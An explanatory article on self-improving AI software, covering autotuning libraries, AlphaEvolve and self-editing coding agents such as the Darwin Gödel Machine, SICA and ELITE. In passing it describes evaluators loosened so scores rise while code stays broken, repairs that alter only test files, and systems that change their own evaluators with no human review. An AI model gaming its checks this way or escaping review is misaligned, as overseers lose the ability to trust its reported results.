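# AI Systems That Measure and Rewrite Their Own Code

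## What it means for software to improve itself

Self-improving software measures how well it performs, produces alternative ways of doing its work, and keeps the ones that score better. In the strongest case it also rewrites the part of itself that does the improving, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. The idea is nearly as old as computing, but it remained mostly theoretical for decades. That changed once language models could write working code, because they could then edit the programs built around them. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, gathered 1,250 papers on the subject from 2024 to mid-2026, and 74 per cent of them date from 2026 (their searches favoured recent work, so the share somewhat overstates the growth). They also complain that the term "self-improving" is used both for a chatbot that corrects a slip in its own draft and for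 a system that rewrites its own source code.

### A coding agent and its parts

A program that fixes bugs in a software library might receive a report that the library's date function crashes on 29 February. It then has to find the fault, correct it and check the correction.

An agent consists of a base model and a scaffold, which run in a loop until the task is finished. The base model is a trained language model that takes in text and produces text. What it learned in training is stored in its weights, a very large collection of numbers. Prompted once with a bug report, the base model can suggest a correction, but it can't open a file or check whether the correction works. The scaffold (many papers say "harness") is the prompts, tools, memory and ordinary code that give the model the report, let it search and edit files and run tests, and determine when it stops. In most experiments with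 self-editing agents, only the scaffold changes and the base model stays the same. The scaffold is text, so both a programmer and the agent can read and edit it.

Versions of the agent can be compared on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. The tasks might be 200 old bugs from the library, each with a test that fails before a correct repair and passes after it. Held-out tasks are extra ones, perhaps 50 more bugs, that nobody uses to choose between versions. They matter because a search that tries many versions and keeps the top scorer partly selects for luck and for fit to the quirks of the original 200 bugs. A gain that also appears on the other 50 is much more likely to be real.

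The improver proposes changes to the agent. In this example, it could be the same base model, given a separate prompt to read the agent's logs and edit the scaffold. The evaluator scores the changed version, and that score determines whether the change is kept. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses "improver" for the whole mechanism that proposes, evaluates, selects and applies a change. The narrower sense is more useful for diagnosing failures because it separates bad proposals, which usually waste only one test each, from a bad evaluator, which lets bad proposals into the agent.

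### The loop

One round of improvement has five steps. The numbers are invented.

1. Run. The agent attempts the 200 benchmark bugs, and the scaffold logs everything it does.
2. Measure. The evaluator runs the tests and counts 80 successful repairs.
3. Diagnose. The improver reads the logs of the 120 failures and looks for causes. In 30 of them the faulty function sat far down a long file, and the scaffold's file viewer shows only the first 300 lines.
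4. Change. The improver rewrites the viewer so that the agent can scroll.
5. Keep or discard. The new version attempts the same 200 bugs and repairs 95. The evaluator keeps it, and the next round starts from there. At 78, the old version would have stayed.

Diagnosis is the step a system can most easily do without. Evolution works without it. *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002) describes evolution as design-and-test with the intelligence set to zero, because mutations are random and only the testing selects among them. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a 2025 coding agent that edits its own code, includes a diagnosis step.

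Liu and colleagues write a round as

$$X^{(k+1)} = \mathcal{I}^{(k)}\left(X^{(k)}; \Phi^{(k)}\right)$$

where $X^{(k)}$ is whatever the system is changing at version $k$, $\Phi^{(k)}$ is the feedback from running and measuring it, and $\mathcal{I}^{(k)}$ is the improver in their wide sense. The small $k$ on the improver is easy to overlook, and a good deal hangs on it. In many systems that term never changes: one and the same improver works on a succession of better agents.

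### Five things that can change

The smallest kind of self-improvement changes only the answer to one task. An agent writes a repair for a leap-year crash, the test still fails, and it writes a better one. The agent itself is unchanged when it starts on the next bug report. Even this limited improvement is not guaranteed. Chen, Wang and Qu cite an influential finding that language models largely fail to correct their own reasoning without outside feedback, and that naive attempts can make the answers worse. A failing test provides outside feedback, which helps explain why so much of this work uses code.

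An agent can also change how it chooses among existing routines. Suppose the scaffold contains two ways of locating a fault, a keyword search and a trace of the function calls that led up to the crash. The agent records how often each one leads to a successful repair, and comes to use the trace for crashes and the search for wrong output. This preference lasts from one bug to the next and may help a lot. But the agent is still choosing among routines that its programmers wrote, so its performance is limited by the best choice available.

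Retained code or weights are another matter. The scrolling file viewer was on nobody's menu, and it serves every later bug. Training the base model on transcripts of successful repairs would have the same lasting character, with the change sitting in the weights. Chen, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Vision in the Era of Agents*, a survey of agents that work with images, write this case as

$$\mathcal{A}_{k+1} = U_0\left(\mathcal{A}_k, \mathcal{E}_{\le k}\right)$$

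Here the agent $\mathcal{A}$ changes and its experience $\mathcal{E}$ accumulates, but the updater $U_0$, which turns experience into changes, stays fixed. Several methods called recursive self-improvement have been placed in this category. AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's system for discovering algorithms, has an even narrower target. *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (2026) notes that it rewrites the program it is searching for but not its own search procedure.

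The improver can also be revised. Suppose it reads ten failure logs at random and proposes one edit, and a revised version sorts all 120 failures by cause and targets the largest group. The revision doesn't immediately help the agent fix more bugs. Any benefit comes over the following rounds, when a larger share of the proposed edits work.

The last part is the evaluator. The original evaluator accepts a repair if the bug's own test passes. A stricter one also runs the rest of the library's tests and rejects a repair that breaks something else. The agent's score may well drop even though the evaluator has improved. A looser one might accept any repair that runs without an error message, and the score would then rise sharply while the library stayed as broken as before. Scores from before and after a change of evaluator are not comparable, which is a good reason to list the evaluator separately.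 Chen, Ge and colleagues treat it as one component of the updater, which is also defensible because a better evaluator improves the choice of later changes.

### When improvement is recursive

A change is recursive if it helps the system make better improvements in later rounds. In *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, Yampolskiy (2015) says that such a system "gets better at getting better". The improver that sorts failures by cause qualifies if its later proposals are better, and so does the stricter evaluator if it leads to better choices. An improver that proposes worse edits after being rewritten does not qualify, however extensive the rewrite.

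A rising score does not prove that a system has become better at improving itself. An improver that never changes could find ten useful edits in ten rounds and take the agent from 80 repairs to 150. Round eleven would still be no easier than round one, and probably harder, because the obvious faults were fixed first. Even an accelerating score would not be proof. Yudkowsky's example is human culture, where knowledge grew faster and faster because knowing things helps people learn more, while their brains stayed roughly constant. He calls this weak self-improvement, in which a fixed improver works on a body of material that builds on itself. In strong self-improvement, the gains also make the improver better. The direct check is a swap test, which gives an earlier and a later improver the same starting agent and the same budget and compares what they produce.

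For a coding agent, repairing a library and repairing its own scaffold are similar work, so a system can use the agent itself as its improver. A scrolling viewer, for example, helps the agent read both the library and its own long source files, so a single edit could make it better at repairing software and at improving itself. Liu and colleagues warn, however, that a more capable agent is not necessarily better at generating further improvements. Skill at short repairs with a clear test may be little help in deciding what to change in a scaffold.

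Working on itself is not enough to make a program self-improving. Yampolskiy describes a program that speeds up other programs and then runs on its own source code. The first pass might make it 20 per cent faster and the second 3 per cent, and after a few more there is nothing left to gain. The program runs faster but still does the same job. He also rules out buying more memory, and would require a system to engineer a faster kind.

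Definitions of recursive self-improvement differ in how much they require. Yampolskiy expects a truly recursive system to escape diminishing returns and make increasingly substantial improvements. Under a plainer definition, an improver that gets 5 per cent better once and then stalls has improved recursively, if only just. The plainer definition seems preferable because it leaves the size of later gains an empirical question. The choice of definition affects how one reads claims about existing systems. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that no deployed system has convincingly reached the top level, at which the improved ability to improve sets off a potentially unbounded feedback loop.

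This kind of self-improvement has little to do with self-modifying code in the older sense, where a program overwrites its own instructions as it runs. Programmers on early machines used self-modifying code to save memory. The Linux kernel still patches itself at start-up to suit the processor, and virus writers use self-modification to hide their programs from scanners. In each case, a programmer worked out the change in advance, and the program doesn't compare different versions of itself and keep the best one. The bug-fixing agent, by contrast, can write a new version of its scaffold to disk for a separate process to start and test, while the running copy stays unchanged.

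### Good's argument and the seed AI

The classic argument for taking recursion seriously comes from the British statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), he already held that a capable enough machine could design a better one, and that an "explosion" would follow. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) gives the full argument, defining an ultraintelligent machine as one that far outdoes the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design still better ones, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell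 us how to keep it under control". He found it curious that hardly anyone outside science fiction raised this point.

A machine that designs better than any human will build something better than humans would have built, but it does not follow that it can build something better than itself, let alone that every successor can do the same. J. Storrs Hall makes this point in *Self-Improving AI* (2007). If people could, given time, create an artificial mind equal to a human one, that mind could create another at the same level, but this does not logically imply that either mind could improve without limit. How far successive machines improve depends on whether each gain increases their ability to find the next one by more than the difficulty of finding it increases.

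Yudkowsky's "seed AI" starts with much less intelligence than the machine in Good's story, which is already far beyond people. Its builders design it to understand and modify itself, so that whatever intelligence it has can help build the rest. Yudkowsky expected human programmers to do nearly all the work in the early stages, and described recursive self-improvement as a consequence of such a design and "not a cheap way to achieve AI".

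### Where the "self" is

Self-improvement need not involve a single machine working on its own source code, as both of those pictures suggest. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), uses "self" in a purely structural sense: AI helps with the research that produces better AI, which then helps more. This can happen through better code and designs, through data, when the output of one generation of models becomes training material for the next, or through specialisation within groups of agents, where the effort saved goes into further growth.

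The bug-fixing agent could easily be part of such an arrangement. One agent repairs the library, a second reads its logs and edits its scaffold, and an engineer approves the edits. Another team trains the next base model, partly on the first agent's repairs, and uses that agent to maintain the training code. None of these programs rewrites itself, but the company as a whole can be seen as a system that modifies itself.

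Whether people using AI to build better AI counts as self-improvement depends on whether the people must be enhanced too. Yampolskiy has a category for it, indirect recursive improvement, but in 2015 he declined to apply the word "self" to ordinary AI research because the scientists themselves stayed unenhanced. Genewein and colleagues count AI help with research code, chip design and the tuning of training runs as weak recursive loops that are arguably already running. Their approach seems more useful, since a team whose tools help it build the next tools faster meets the condition that one round of improvement helps later rounds, even if the people are unchanged.

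Chen, Wang and Qu distinguish three arrangements for checking changes. In the first, a person reviews every change. In the second, the system uses an automatic signal to select changes, while people audit the results and control what goes into use. In the third, the system generates, validates and applies its own changes with no human review. Nearly all of the work they surveyed falls under the second arrangement. Work on systems that run without review is sparse, and they judge that the safety stakes are concentrated in the systems of this kind that also rewrite their own evaluators.

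## Software that times its own routines and keeps the best

The simplest and most dependable self-improving software holds several routines that do the same job, times them, and uses the fastest. Every routine already works, so a bad choice wastes time but can't produce a wrong answer. Later systems also write new routines, which aren't guaranteed to be correct.

### The algorithm selection problem

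John Rice, a computer scientist at Purdue University, gave the problem its general form in *The Algorithm Selection Problem* (1975), which came out as a book chapter a year later. There is a space of problems $P$ and a set of algorithms $A$. Each problem $x$ has features $f(x)$, which are facts about it that a program can measure before solving it. A performance measure $c(a, x)$ gives the cost of running algorithm $a$ on problem $x$, usually in time. The task is to find a mapping $S$ from features to algorithms that keeps the total cost low:

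$$S^{*} = \arg\min_{S} \sum_{x \in P} c\big(S(f(x)),\, x\big)$$

Sorting a list is a simple example. Insertion sort takes the items one at a time and moves each back past the larger ones before it, which requires about $n^2/4$ steps for $n$ items in random order. Merge sort splits the list in half, sorts each half the same way and merges the results. Suppose that takes $3n\log_2 n$ steps.

| Items | Insertion sort | Merge sort |
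|---|---|---|
| 32 | 256 | 480 |
| 64 | 1,024 | 1,152 |
| 128 | 4,096 | 2,688 |
| 256 | 16,384 | 6,144 |

A program that times both at these sizes learns to switch somewhere between 64 and 128 items, and a few more timings would put the switch at about 75. The switching point depends on the machine, so it makes sense to take the timings on the computer that will do the work. If slow memory raised merge sort's multiplier from 3 to 5, for example, the switch would move to about 143.

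Length is the only feature here, so the program can't detect when a list is already nearly in order. Insertion sort is very fast on such lists, whatever their length. The program could add a second feature by counting the neighbouring pairs that are out of order, which takes 127 comparisons for 128 items. But a list of that size made of two sorted halves in the wrong order has just one such pair, and insertion sort still needs 4,096 moves to fix it. A selector can only be as good as its features, and features take time to compute. The perfect feature would be the running time of every algorithm on the problem, but measuring it means running them all, so the choice would no longer save any time.

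### Libraries that tune themselves

Step counts like those in the table are a poor guide to speed on a real processor, which may spend much of its time waiting for data from memory. Autotuning libraries therefore time their own routines. ATLAS, a library for matrix arithmetic, does this when a user installs it. *Automated Empirical Optimizations of Software and the ATLAS project* (Whaley, Petitet and Dongarra, 2000) describes how the installer first probes the machine to find the size of its fastest cache and the number of registers it can use. A code generator then writes many versions of matrix multiplication, which differ in how they cut the matrices into blocks and how far they unroll their loops. The installer times them and keeps the fastest, which takes one to two hours for each numerical precision.

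As in the sorting example, ATLAS chooses between two methods based on the size of the input. Copying two matrices into a tidier layout speeds up their multiplication, but the copying itself takes time. The installer times multiplication with and without copying at increasing sizes and records the size at which copying becomes faster overall. On some machines, copying is never faster for some shapes of matrix.

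Whaley and colleagues compared ATLAS with the manufacturer's hand-tuned library on each machine that had one. ATLAS typically came close to matching these libraries in matrix multiplication, and did worst on a Sun UltraSPARC. Automatic tuning still proved useful on that processor when its compiler improved. The first available version of gcc for it could use only 16 of its 32 floating-point registers, so ATLAS chose code that used about 16. When a later compiler could use the rest, a fresh installation of ATLAS found faster code within hours, whereas hand-tuning would have required writing the library twice. The timings must be reliable because a noisy measurement can rank the wrong routine first, which is a much bigger problem when scoring an agent. ATLAS times long runs of work so that results repeat even on a busy machine.

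FFTW applies the idea to the discrete Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into its frequencies. A large transform can be split into smaller ones in many ways, and the library includes about 150 ready-made fragments of code for the small ones. Its planner assembles these into complete plans, runs many of them and keeps the fastest. In *The Design and Implementation of FFTW3* (2005), Frigo and Johnson tested it against more than 50 other implementations and found it generally faster than the other public ones and comparable to the manufacturers' own. They also found that the methods with the fewest arithmetic operations were often no longer the fastest. The planner needs a precise clock to time its plans, so FFTW uses estimates instead on processors whose cycle counter it can't read, according to the manual page *Cycle Counters*.

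### Predicting instead of timing

An hour of tuning is worthwhile for a job that will run thousands of times, but not for a problem that someone needs to solve only once. For one-off problems, solver portfolios instead predict which routine will be fastest.

The best-known example, SATzilla, works on Boolean satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether any assignment of true and false to the variables in a logical formula makes the formula true. No single solver is fastest on every formula. SATzilla measures features of a new formula, such as the ratio of clauses to variables and the progress of a short trial search. A statistical model fitted to earlier runs then predicts how long each solver would take, and SATzilla runs the one with the lowest prediction. It won three gold medals at the 2007 SAT Competition, using solvers that other people had written. Some features take tens or even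 hundreds of seconds to compute on a large formula, which can use up the time that a good choice of solver would have saved.

### From choosing routines to writing them

All of these programs can choose only from what their authors listed or built into the code generator. Genetic improvement is less restricted. It starts from a working program, makes small edits to the source code (sometimes to the machine code), and runs the old and new versions on the same test inputs. If the outputs still match and the new version is faster or uses less memory, it keeps the edit. The same method can repair bugs, in which case the outputs are supposed to change.

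Testing can't guarantee that two versions of a program behave the same, because versions that agree on a thousand inputs may differ on the next one. Random edits are also wasteful, since most break the program or do nothing useful. Language models help a lot with this waste because they can propose edits that a programmer might plausibly try, but they don't make the tests any more conclusive.

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, is the best-documented system of this kind. Its predecessor FunSearch evolved single functions of 10 to 20 lines and drew millions of samples from small models. AlphaEvolve works on whole files, and thousands of samples are enough. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe the loop:

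1. A person supplies a starting program, marks the blocks of code that may change, and writes an evaluation function that returns one or more scores.
2. The system draws a parent program from an archive of earlier attempts, along with a few others as inspiration.
3. It builds a prompt from these programs, their scores and any background material that the person has added.
4. A language model replies with edits, each giving a passage to find and the text to replace it with. In the 2025 version, Gemini 2.0 Flash supplied many quick ideas and the stronger Gemini 2.0 Pro supplied occasional better ones.
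5. The system applies the edits and scores the result. Easy tests can come first, so that a hopeless program never reaches the expensive ones.
6. Promising programs go into the archive, and the loop starts again.

*Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), which applies the system to computing on encrypted data, explains that the archive balances scores against variety in traits such as program length, so that the search doesn't narrow to one approach. When Novikov and colleagues removed the archive and gave the model the same starting program every time, results got worse on both problems they tried. Results were also worse when they used only the small language model, which they tested on one problem.

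The loop doesn't seem to depend on Google's models either. *CodeEvolve* (2025), a similar open-source system, matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on 5 of 9 benchmarks.

### What AlphaEvolve found

One of its first results in production was a rule for Google's data centres. A machine that has run out of memory can't take another job, even if half of its processor capacity is free, so that capacity goes to waste. AlphaEvolve evolved a short function that ranks the machines available for a job. If the job would take a fraction $c$ of a machine's free processor capacity and a fraction $m$ of its free memory, the score is

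$$-\left(c + m + \frac{m}{c} + \frac{c}{m}\right)$$

and the highest score wins. The two ratios penalise lopsided fits. A machine where the job would take 20 per cent of both scores −2.4, while one where it would take 10 per cent of the processor and 40 per cent of the memory scores −4.75. Google tested the rule on recent workloads that the search had not used, then put it into service across all its data centres. It recovers 0.7 per cent of the company's computing capacity on average, and by the time of Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), the public announcement, it had been running for over a year.

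In a second search, AlphaEvolve worked on a kernel, a small and heavily used routine, that multiplies matrices during Gemini's training. It looked for a better rule for cutting the matrices into tiles, using half of the matrix shapes that engineers had collected to guide the search and the other half to test the results. With the new rule, the kernel ran 23 per cent faster on average than with the rule experts had designed, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1 per cent.

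In both cases people had arranged the task so that a bad proposal could do little harm. The scheduling function only ranks machines that another program has already judged able to run the job, and the tiling rule changes how the kernel divides up a multiplication without changing the mathematics. Limiting what the system could change restored the guarantee that autotuning libraries had offered. That guarantee wasn't available when AlphaEvolve edited compiler-generated code for attention, a core operation in language models, and made the kernel 32 per cent faster. So the system compared each version with the original on random inputs, and human experts then confirmed that the final one was correct for every possible input.

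AlphaEvolve also removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit in Google's AI chips. This result was less useful because the chip-design tools used later in the process independently made the same improvement, according to Novikov and colleagues.

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), an update published a year later, describes a system the company regularly uses to design its next chips. In two days, the system found better policies for deciding what a cache should discard, a job that had previously taken people months. It also made Google's Spanner database write 20 per cent less surplus data to storage. The payments company Klarna used it to double the training speed of one of its largest models. That is far more than the 1 per cent gain for Gemini, probably because Google's engineers had already tuned Gemini's training heavily.

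### How much of this came back to AlphaEvolve

Gemini models propose AlphaEvolve's edits, and one of those edits cut Gemini's training time by 1 per cent. The system therefore improved the production of its own base model, but a 100-day training run would finish only one day early. This doesn't make the resulting model better at proposing edits unless the developers use the saved day for more training, and one day would add little. Anthropic tests its models on a related task, speeding up training code.

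The published figures also allow a rough estimate of how much more time this kernel could save. A 23 per cent speedup cuts the kernel's own running time by about 19 per cent. If that shortened the whole training run by 1 per cent, the kernel originally took up roughly 5 per cent of the run. Making it infinitely fast would have saved only another 4 per cent or so. Further savings would have to come from other parts of the training code, each needing its own search.

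The saving in engineers' time may matter more. Novikov and colleagues say that the time needed to tune the kernel fell from several months (weeks, according to the announcement) to days, which lets a team try more ideas before the next model. Even so, in 2025 they judged that "the gains are moderate" and that each turn of the feedback loop took months. They suggested a more direct route, training the next base model on what AlphaEvolve produces. Unlike a faster kernel, which changes only the model's cost, this would change its ability.

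### What stays fixed

People decide what counts as better in all of these systems. That is easy for ATLAS and FFTW, where the measure is running time, but much harder in mathematics or engineering. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), a study of AlphaEvolve on mathematical problems, notes that the user typically provides the evaluator. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that expert users spent many months discovering the constraints and scoring that would steer the system towards valid solutions. AlphaEvolve is of little use where nobody can write an automatic score, as with most laboratory experiments, and Novikov and colleagues call this its main limitation.

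People also set the space of possible changes. Frigo and Johnson point out that FFTW can only solve problems it can express, so the way it represents a problem limits the plans it can find. AlphaEvolve's space is far larger because it can put almost any code between the markers, but a person still places the markers. The commercial version is narrower than the research system. Google Cloud's *Use AlphaEvolve* lists Python as the only supported language, and Google has tested it on one stretch of code at a time.

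The search procedure itself hardly changes. ATLAS could tune a hundred machines and be no better at tuning the next one. SATzilla's predictions improve with more data, but the method of fitting them stays as its programmers wrote it. AlphaEvolve is a partial exception because its language model also suggests instructions for its own prompts, which the system evolves alongside the programs. Switching this off made results worse on the matrix problem, so a small part of the search procedure does improve. The rules for sampling the archive and the code that runs the loop do not change.

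In principle, someone could mark AlphaEvolve's own search code as the program to evolve, but the obstacle is the amount of computation required. Scoring a single candidate would mean running a complete search with it, probably on several problems, and one search can already take thousands of proposals. Yu, Gong and colleagues (2026) try something close to this on a smaller scale in *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent*. They object that algorithm selection and related methods "operate over fixed design spaces". In their system, one agent rewrites an optimisation program and a second rewrites both agents' instructions, but the researchers still supply the scoring rule.

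## How an agent diagnoses its failures and rewrites its own code

Unlike AlphaEvolve, a coding agent can work on its own scaffold with the same skills it uses on other code. The best-known system that does this is the *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025). It is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only when it can prove that the change helps. The Darwin Gödel Machine tests each change on coding tasks instead of requiring a proof.

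### One cycle of the Darwin Gödel Machine

The main experiment begins with a single, deliberately simple agent. It runs on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and has two tools, one that runs shell commands and one that can only show or overwrite an entire file. The tasks come from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real issues from open-source Python projects, with hidden tests that check whether a repair works. Zhang and colleagues use the "Verified" subset, which people have checked for unsolvable tasks.

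1. Pick a parent. The system draws an agent at random from the archive. An agent's chance rises with its benchmark score and falls with the number of working children it already has. An agent that solves half of its tasks and has nine such children is about as likely to be picked as one that solves a fifth and has none.
2. Read the logs. A language model receives the parent's code and the log of a task that it failed, along with the issue, the attempted repair, the hidden tests and their results.
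3. Propose one feature. The same model lists possible improvements, chooses one that should help on any repository, and writes it up as if it were an issue on GitHub.
4. Rewrite. The parent receives this issue as an ordinary coding task, except that the repository is its own code.
5. Test. The child attempts 10 benchmark tasks, then 50 more if it can still edit code, and the most promising children go on to 200.
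6. Store or discard. The child joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent.

Only 51.3 per cent of the children in the SWE-bench run could still edit code, so about half of the rewrites broke the agent.

A separate model, OpenAI's o1, does the diagnosis in steps 2 and 3. Zhang and colleagues show this in their appendix, though they describe the parent as analysing its own logs. They chose o1 because it reasoned better than the alternatives at the time, and they see no fundamental obstacle to the agent diagnosing itself. I think the hidden tests matter more than the change of model, because an agent in ordinary use has no answer key to compare its work with.

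 Zhang and colleagues looked through the logs and code changes for memorised test solutions and found none.

### What 80 cycles produced

The system ran for 80 cycles and produced one new agent in each, while the base model's weights stayed the same. The best agent solved 50.0 per cent of 200 SWE-bench tasks, up from 20.0 per cent for the starting agent. OpenHands, the best open-source agent whose results the SWE-bench team had reproduced, solved 51.0 per cent of the same tasks. On the full Polyglot benchmark, a set of programming exercises in six languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. That gain was about a third smaller than the one on the 50 exercises used during the search, where the score rose from 14.0 to 38.0 per cent.

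The winning SWE-bench agent had a better editing tool, which could show chosen lines and replace chosen text. It also made several attempts at a task and had a model pick the best one. Another change added a check for repairs that were empty or altered only the test files. These changes are sensible, but the starting agent left a lot of room for them, so the 30-point gain is weak evidence of how much a well-built agent could improve.

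Two comparison runs each removed one part of the system. In the first, the starting agent made every edit, so the editing agent stayed the same while the agents it edited changed. This run reached 39.0 per cent on SWE-bench and 28.0 per cent on the 50 Polyglot exercises. In the second, the system kept no archive, and each cycle built on the latest working agent. This run reached 23.0 per cent on SWE-bench and made no progress on Polyglot.

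With the fixed improver, only 32.5 per cent of the children could still edit code, compared with 51.3 per cent in the full system. This suggests that the rewritten agents had become better at rewriting agents. The evidence is limited, though, because these comparisons seem to rest on one run each. The full SWE-bench run cost about $22,000, and each comparison run cost about $10,000.

Zhang and colleagues also gave the evolved scaffolds to other base models, to test whether the changes helped only the original one. The SWE-bench scaffold raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 19.0 to 59.5 per cent and o3-mini from 23.0 to 33.0 per cent. The Polyglot scaffold raised two Claude models by only 1.3 and 1.2 points, or about three exercises each, which could easily be noise. Transfer between benchmarks was also uneven. The agent evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9 per cent on Polyglot, nearly as much as the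 one evolved there, but the Polyglot agent scored only 24.5 per cent on SWE-bench.

The SWE-bench run took about two weeks. Its base models are long out of date, and newer models have since saturated SWE-bench, so the comparisons between variants now matter more than the absolute scores.

### Other ways of finding what to change

*A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison, 2025) describes SICA, a system that uses the best agent so far to make the next improvement, with no separate model for diagnosis. This agent looks through the archive of earlier versions and their results, decides what to change, and edits the code. The best agent is the one with the highest weighted score, in which the benchmark score counts for half, and cost and speed for a quarter each.

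Over 15 rounds, which cost about $7,000, SICA's score on 50 SWE-bench tasks rose from 17 to 53 per cent. The score fluctuated along the way, from 47 per cent in round 9 to 27 per cent in round 13 and 53 per cent in round 14. With only 50 tasks, chance typically moves a score near 50 per cent by about 7 points, so many of the smaller changes mean little. SICA also started with a tool that could only overwrite whole files, and soon wrote a better one. Later it added a tool that finds where a Python name is defined.

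The same method achieved little on competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions. The system included o3-mini, which already scored 87 and 79 per cent on these two benchmarks by itself, so rewriting the scaffold could not help much. The main agent often just passed the question to o3-mini. Robeyns and colleagues suspect that some of the added reasoning steps interrupted the model's own reasoning.

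#### Comparing failures

A log from one failed task is weak evidence of a general fault. An agent that fails to fix a date bug may have misread the report, opened the wrong file or lacked a tool, and its log may fit all three explanations. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, August 2026) therefore gives the improver pairs of logs to compare. Sometimes both logs come from one agent working on two tasks, so that the improver can distinguish a recurring fault from an accident. At other times they come from agents in two lineages that attempted the same task. If only one agent succeeded, the difference between the logs may reveal what the other lacks. The archive already holds these logs, so the comparisons require no extra task runs.

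A simple model explains why this should help. Suppose that a task requires a set of capabilities $R$, and the agent fails if any of them is faulty. The improver picks one suspect at random from a set $C$ and, if that suspect really is faulty, repairs it with probability $s$. If $M$ is the set of all faulty capabilities, the chance of a useful repair is

$$p = s \cdot \frac{|C \cap M|}{|C|}$$

After one failure, any capability the task requires could be at fault, so the set of candidates is $C = R_1$. If a second task fails for the same reason, only the capabilities that both tasks require remain candidates, so $C = R_1 \cap R_2$. If each task requires eight capabilities, two of them shared and one of those faulty, the chance of a successful fix rises from $s/8$ to $s/2$. If the failures have different causes, the shared capabilities may all work, and comparing the tasks would mislead the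 improver.

Liu and colleagues tested the Mendel Gödel Machine against the Huxley-Gödel Machine, an earlier system that works from one log at a time. Both used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a small open model, and each had 200 task attempts and 24 rewrites. The starting agent already solved 68.3 per cent of a 60-task SWE-bench subset, which shows how much base models have improved since the Darwin Gödel Machine. The Huxley-Gödel Machine raised this to 73.3 per cent and the Mendel Gödel Machine to 78.3 per cent, a difference of three tasks. The gap was wider on Polyglot, where the Huxley-Gödel Machine raised the score from 50.8 to 77.9 per cent and the Mendel Gödel Machine raised it to 93.2 per cent.

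Removing the comparison across tasks cut the Polyglot score to 79.7 per cent, and removing the comparison across lineages cut it to 74.6 per cent. The second score is below the Huxley-Gödel Machine's, even though the system could still compare across tasks, so scores probably vary by several points between runs by chance. Encouragingly, on SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark not used in the search, the Mendel scaffold raised the score from 16.7 to 26.7 per cent, while the Huxley scaffold lowered it to 13.3 per cent.

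*Group-Evolving Agents* (Weng, Antoniades and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that pools logs and code changes from two parent agents at a time. The system reached 71.0 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 56.7 per cent for a version of the Darwin Gödel Machine with the same newer Claude models and a similar number of agents. Pooling also reduced the average number of rounds needed to repair the agents' own framework from 5 to 1.4.

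#### Reading the code without running the benchmark

*Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (Ren, Rong and colleagues, November 2026) presents ELITE, which works from the agent's source code instead of failure logs. A model reads the code and proposes seven improvements, each aimed at a specific limitation. The system applies each improvement to a separate copy of the parent agent, then automatically checks whether each version compiles and still has the parts an agent needs. The model compares the versions that pass, looks for changes that work well together or conflict, and writes a compatible selection into one new agent. If this agent fails a stricter set of checks, the system keeps the parent.

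In one case, one version had learned to read a command's complete output and another had learned to report whether the command had failed, and the new agent did both.

Ren and colleagues compared the methods using DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the base model. The two older systems used results from 60 SWE-bench Pro tasks to guide their search. ELITE never ran those tasks during its search, and none of the systems used the other two benchmarks. The scores are percentages, averaged over three runs.

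| | SWE-bench Pro | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot | Hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 60.0 | 64.0 | 64.0 | – | – |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 86.7 | 63.3 | 62.7 | 43 | $45 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 88.3 | 65.3 | 64.7 | 16 | $30 |
| ELITE | 85.6 | 73.3 | 69.3 | 5 | $8 |

The Darwin Gödel Machine gained 26.7 points on the 60 tasks that guided its search but scored slightly lower than before on the other two benchmarks, which looks like overfitting to those tasks. Overfitting may not fully explain the gap, because ELITE also gained far more on SWE-bench Pro than on the other benchmarks, without having run any of its tasks. The starting agent probably had faults that lowered its score most on that benchmark.

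ELITE depends heavily on its automatic checks. Without them, its scores fell to 59.4, 51.3 and 45.3 per cent, all below the starting agent's. ELITE also works when the starting agent is not crude. With Claude Opus 5.5, ten rounds raised the SWE-bench Pro score of mini-swe-agent, an established public agent, from 71.7 to 83.3 per cent.

### From prompts to weights

All of these systems edit the scaffold and leave the base model unchanged. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents*, a survey by Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026), orders the possible edits by depth. The shallowest edits change the agent's resources, such as a line in a prompt, a stored note about a repository or a new search tool. Deeper edits change the control code, for example by adding a loop that retries a failed repair. The deepest edits change the model's weights. Deeper edits can affect more of the agent's decisions, but it is harder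 to trace their effects or undo them. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, by Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), makes a similar distinction between scaffold changes, which are usually faster and easier to reverse, and weight changes, which are slower but can improve performance on many tasks.

*Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) introduces SEAL, a system that lets a model direct changes to its own weights. The model reads a passage of text and writes notes listing what follows from it. A standard training program then adjusts the weights to fit these notes, and the updated model answers questions about the passage without seeing it. The notes that lead to the best answers become training examples, so the model also learns to write notes that are more useful for its own training.

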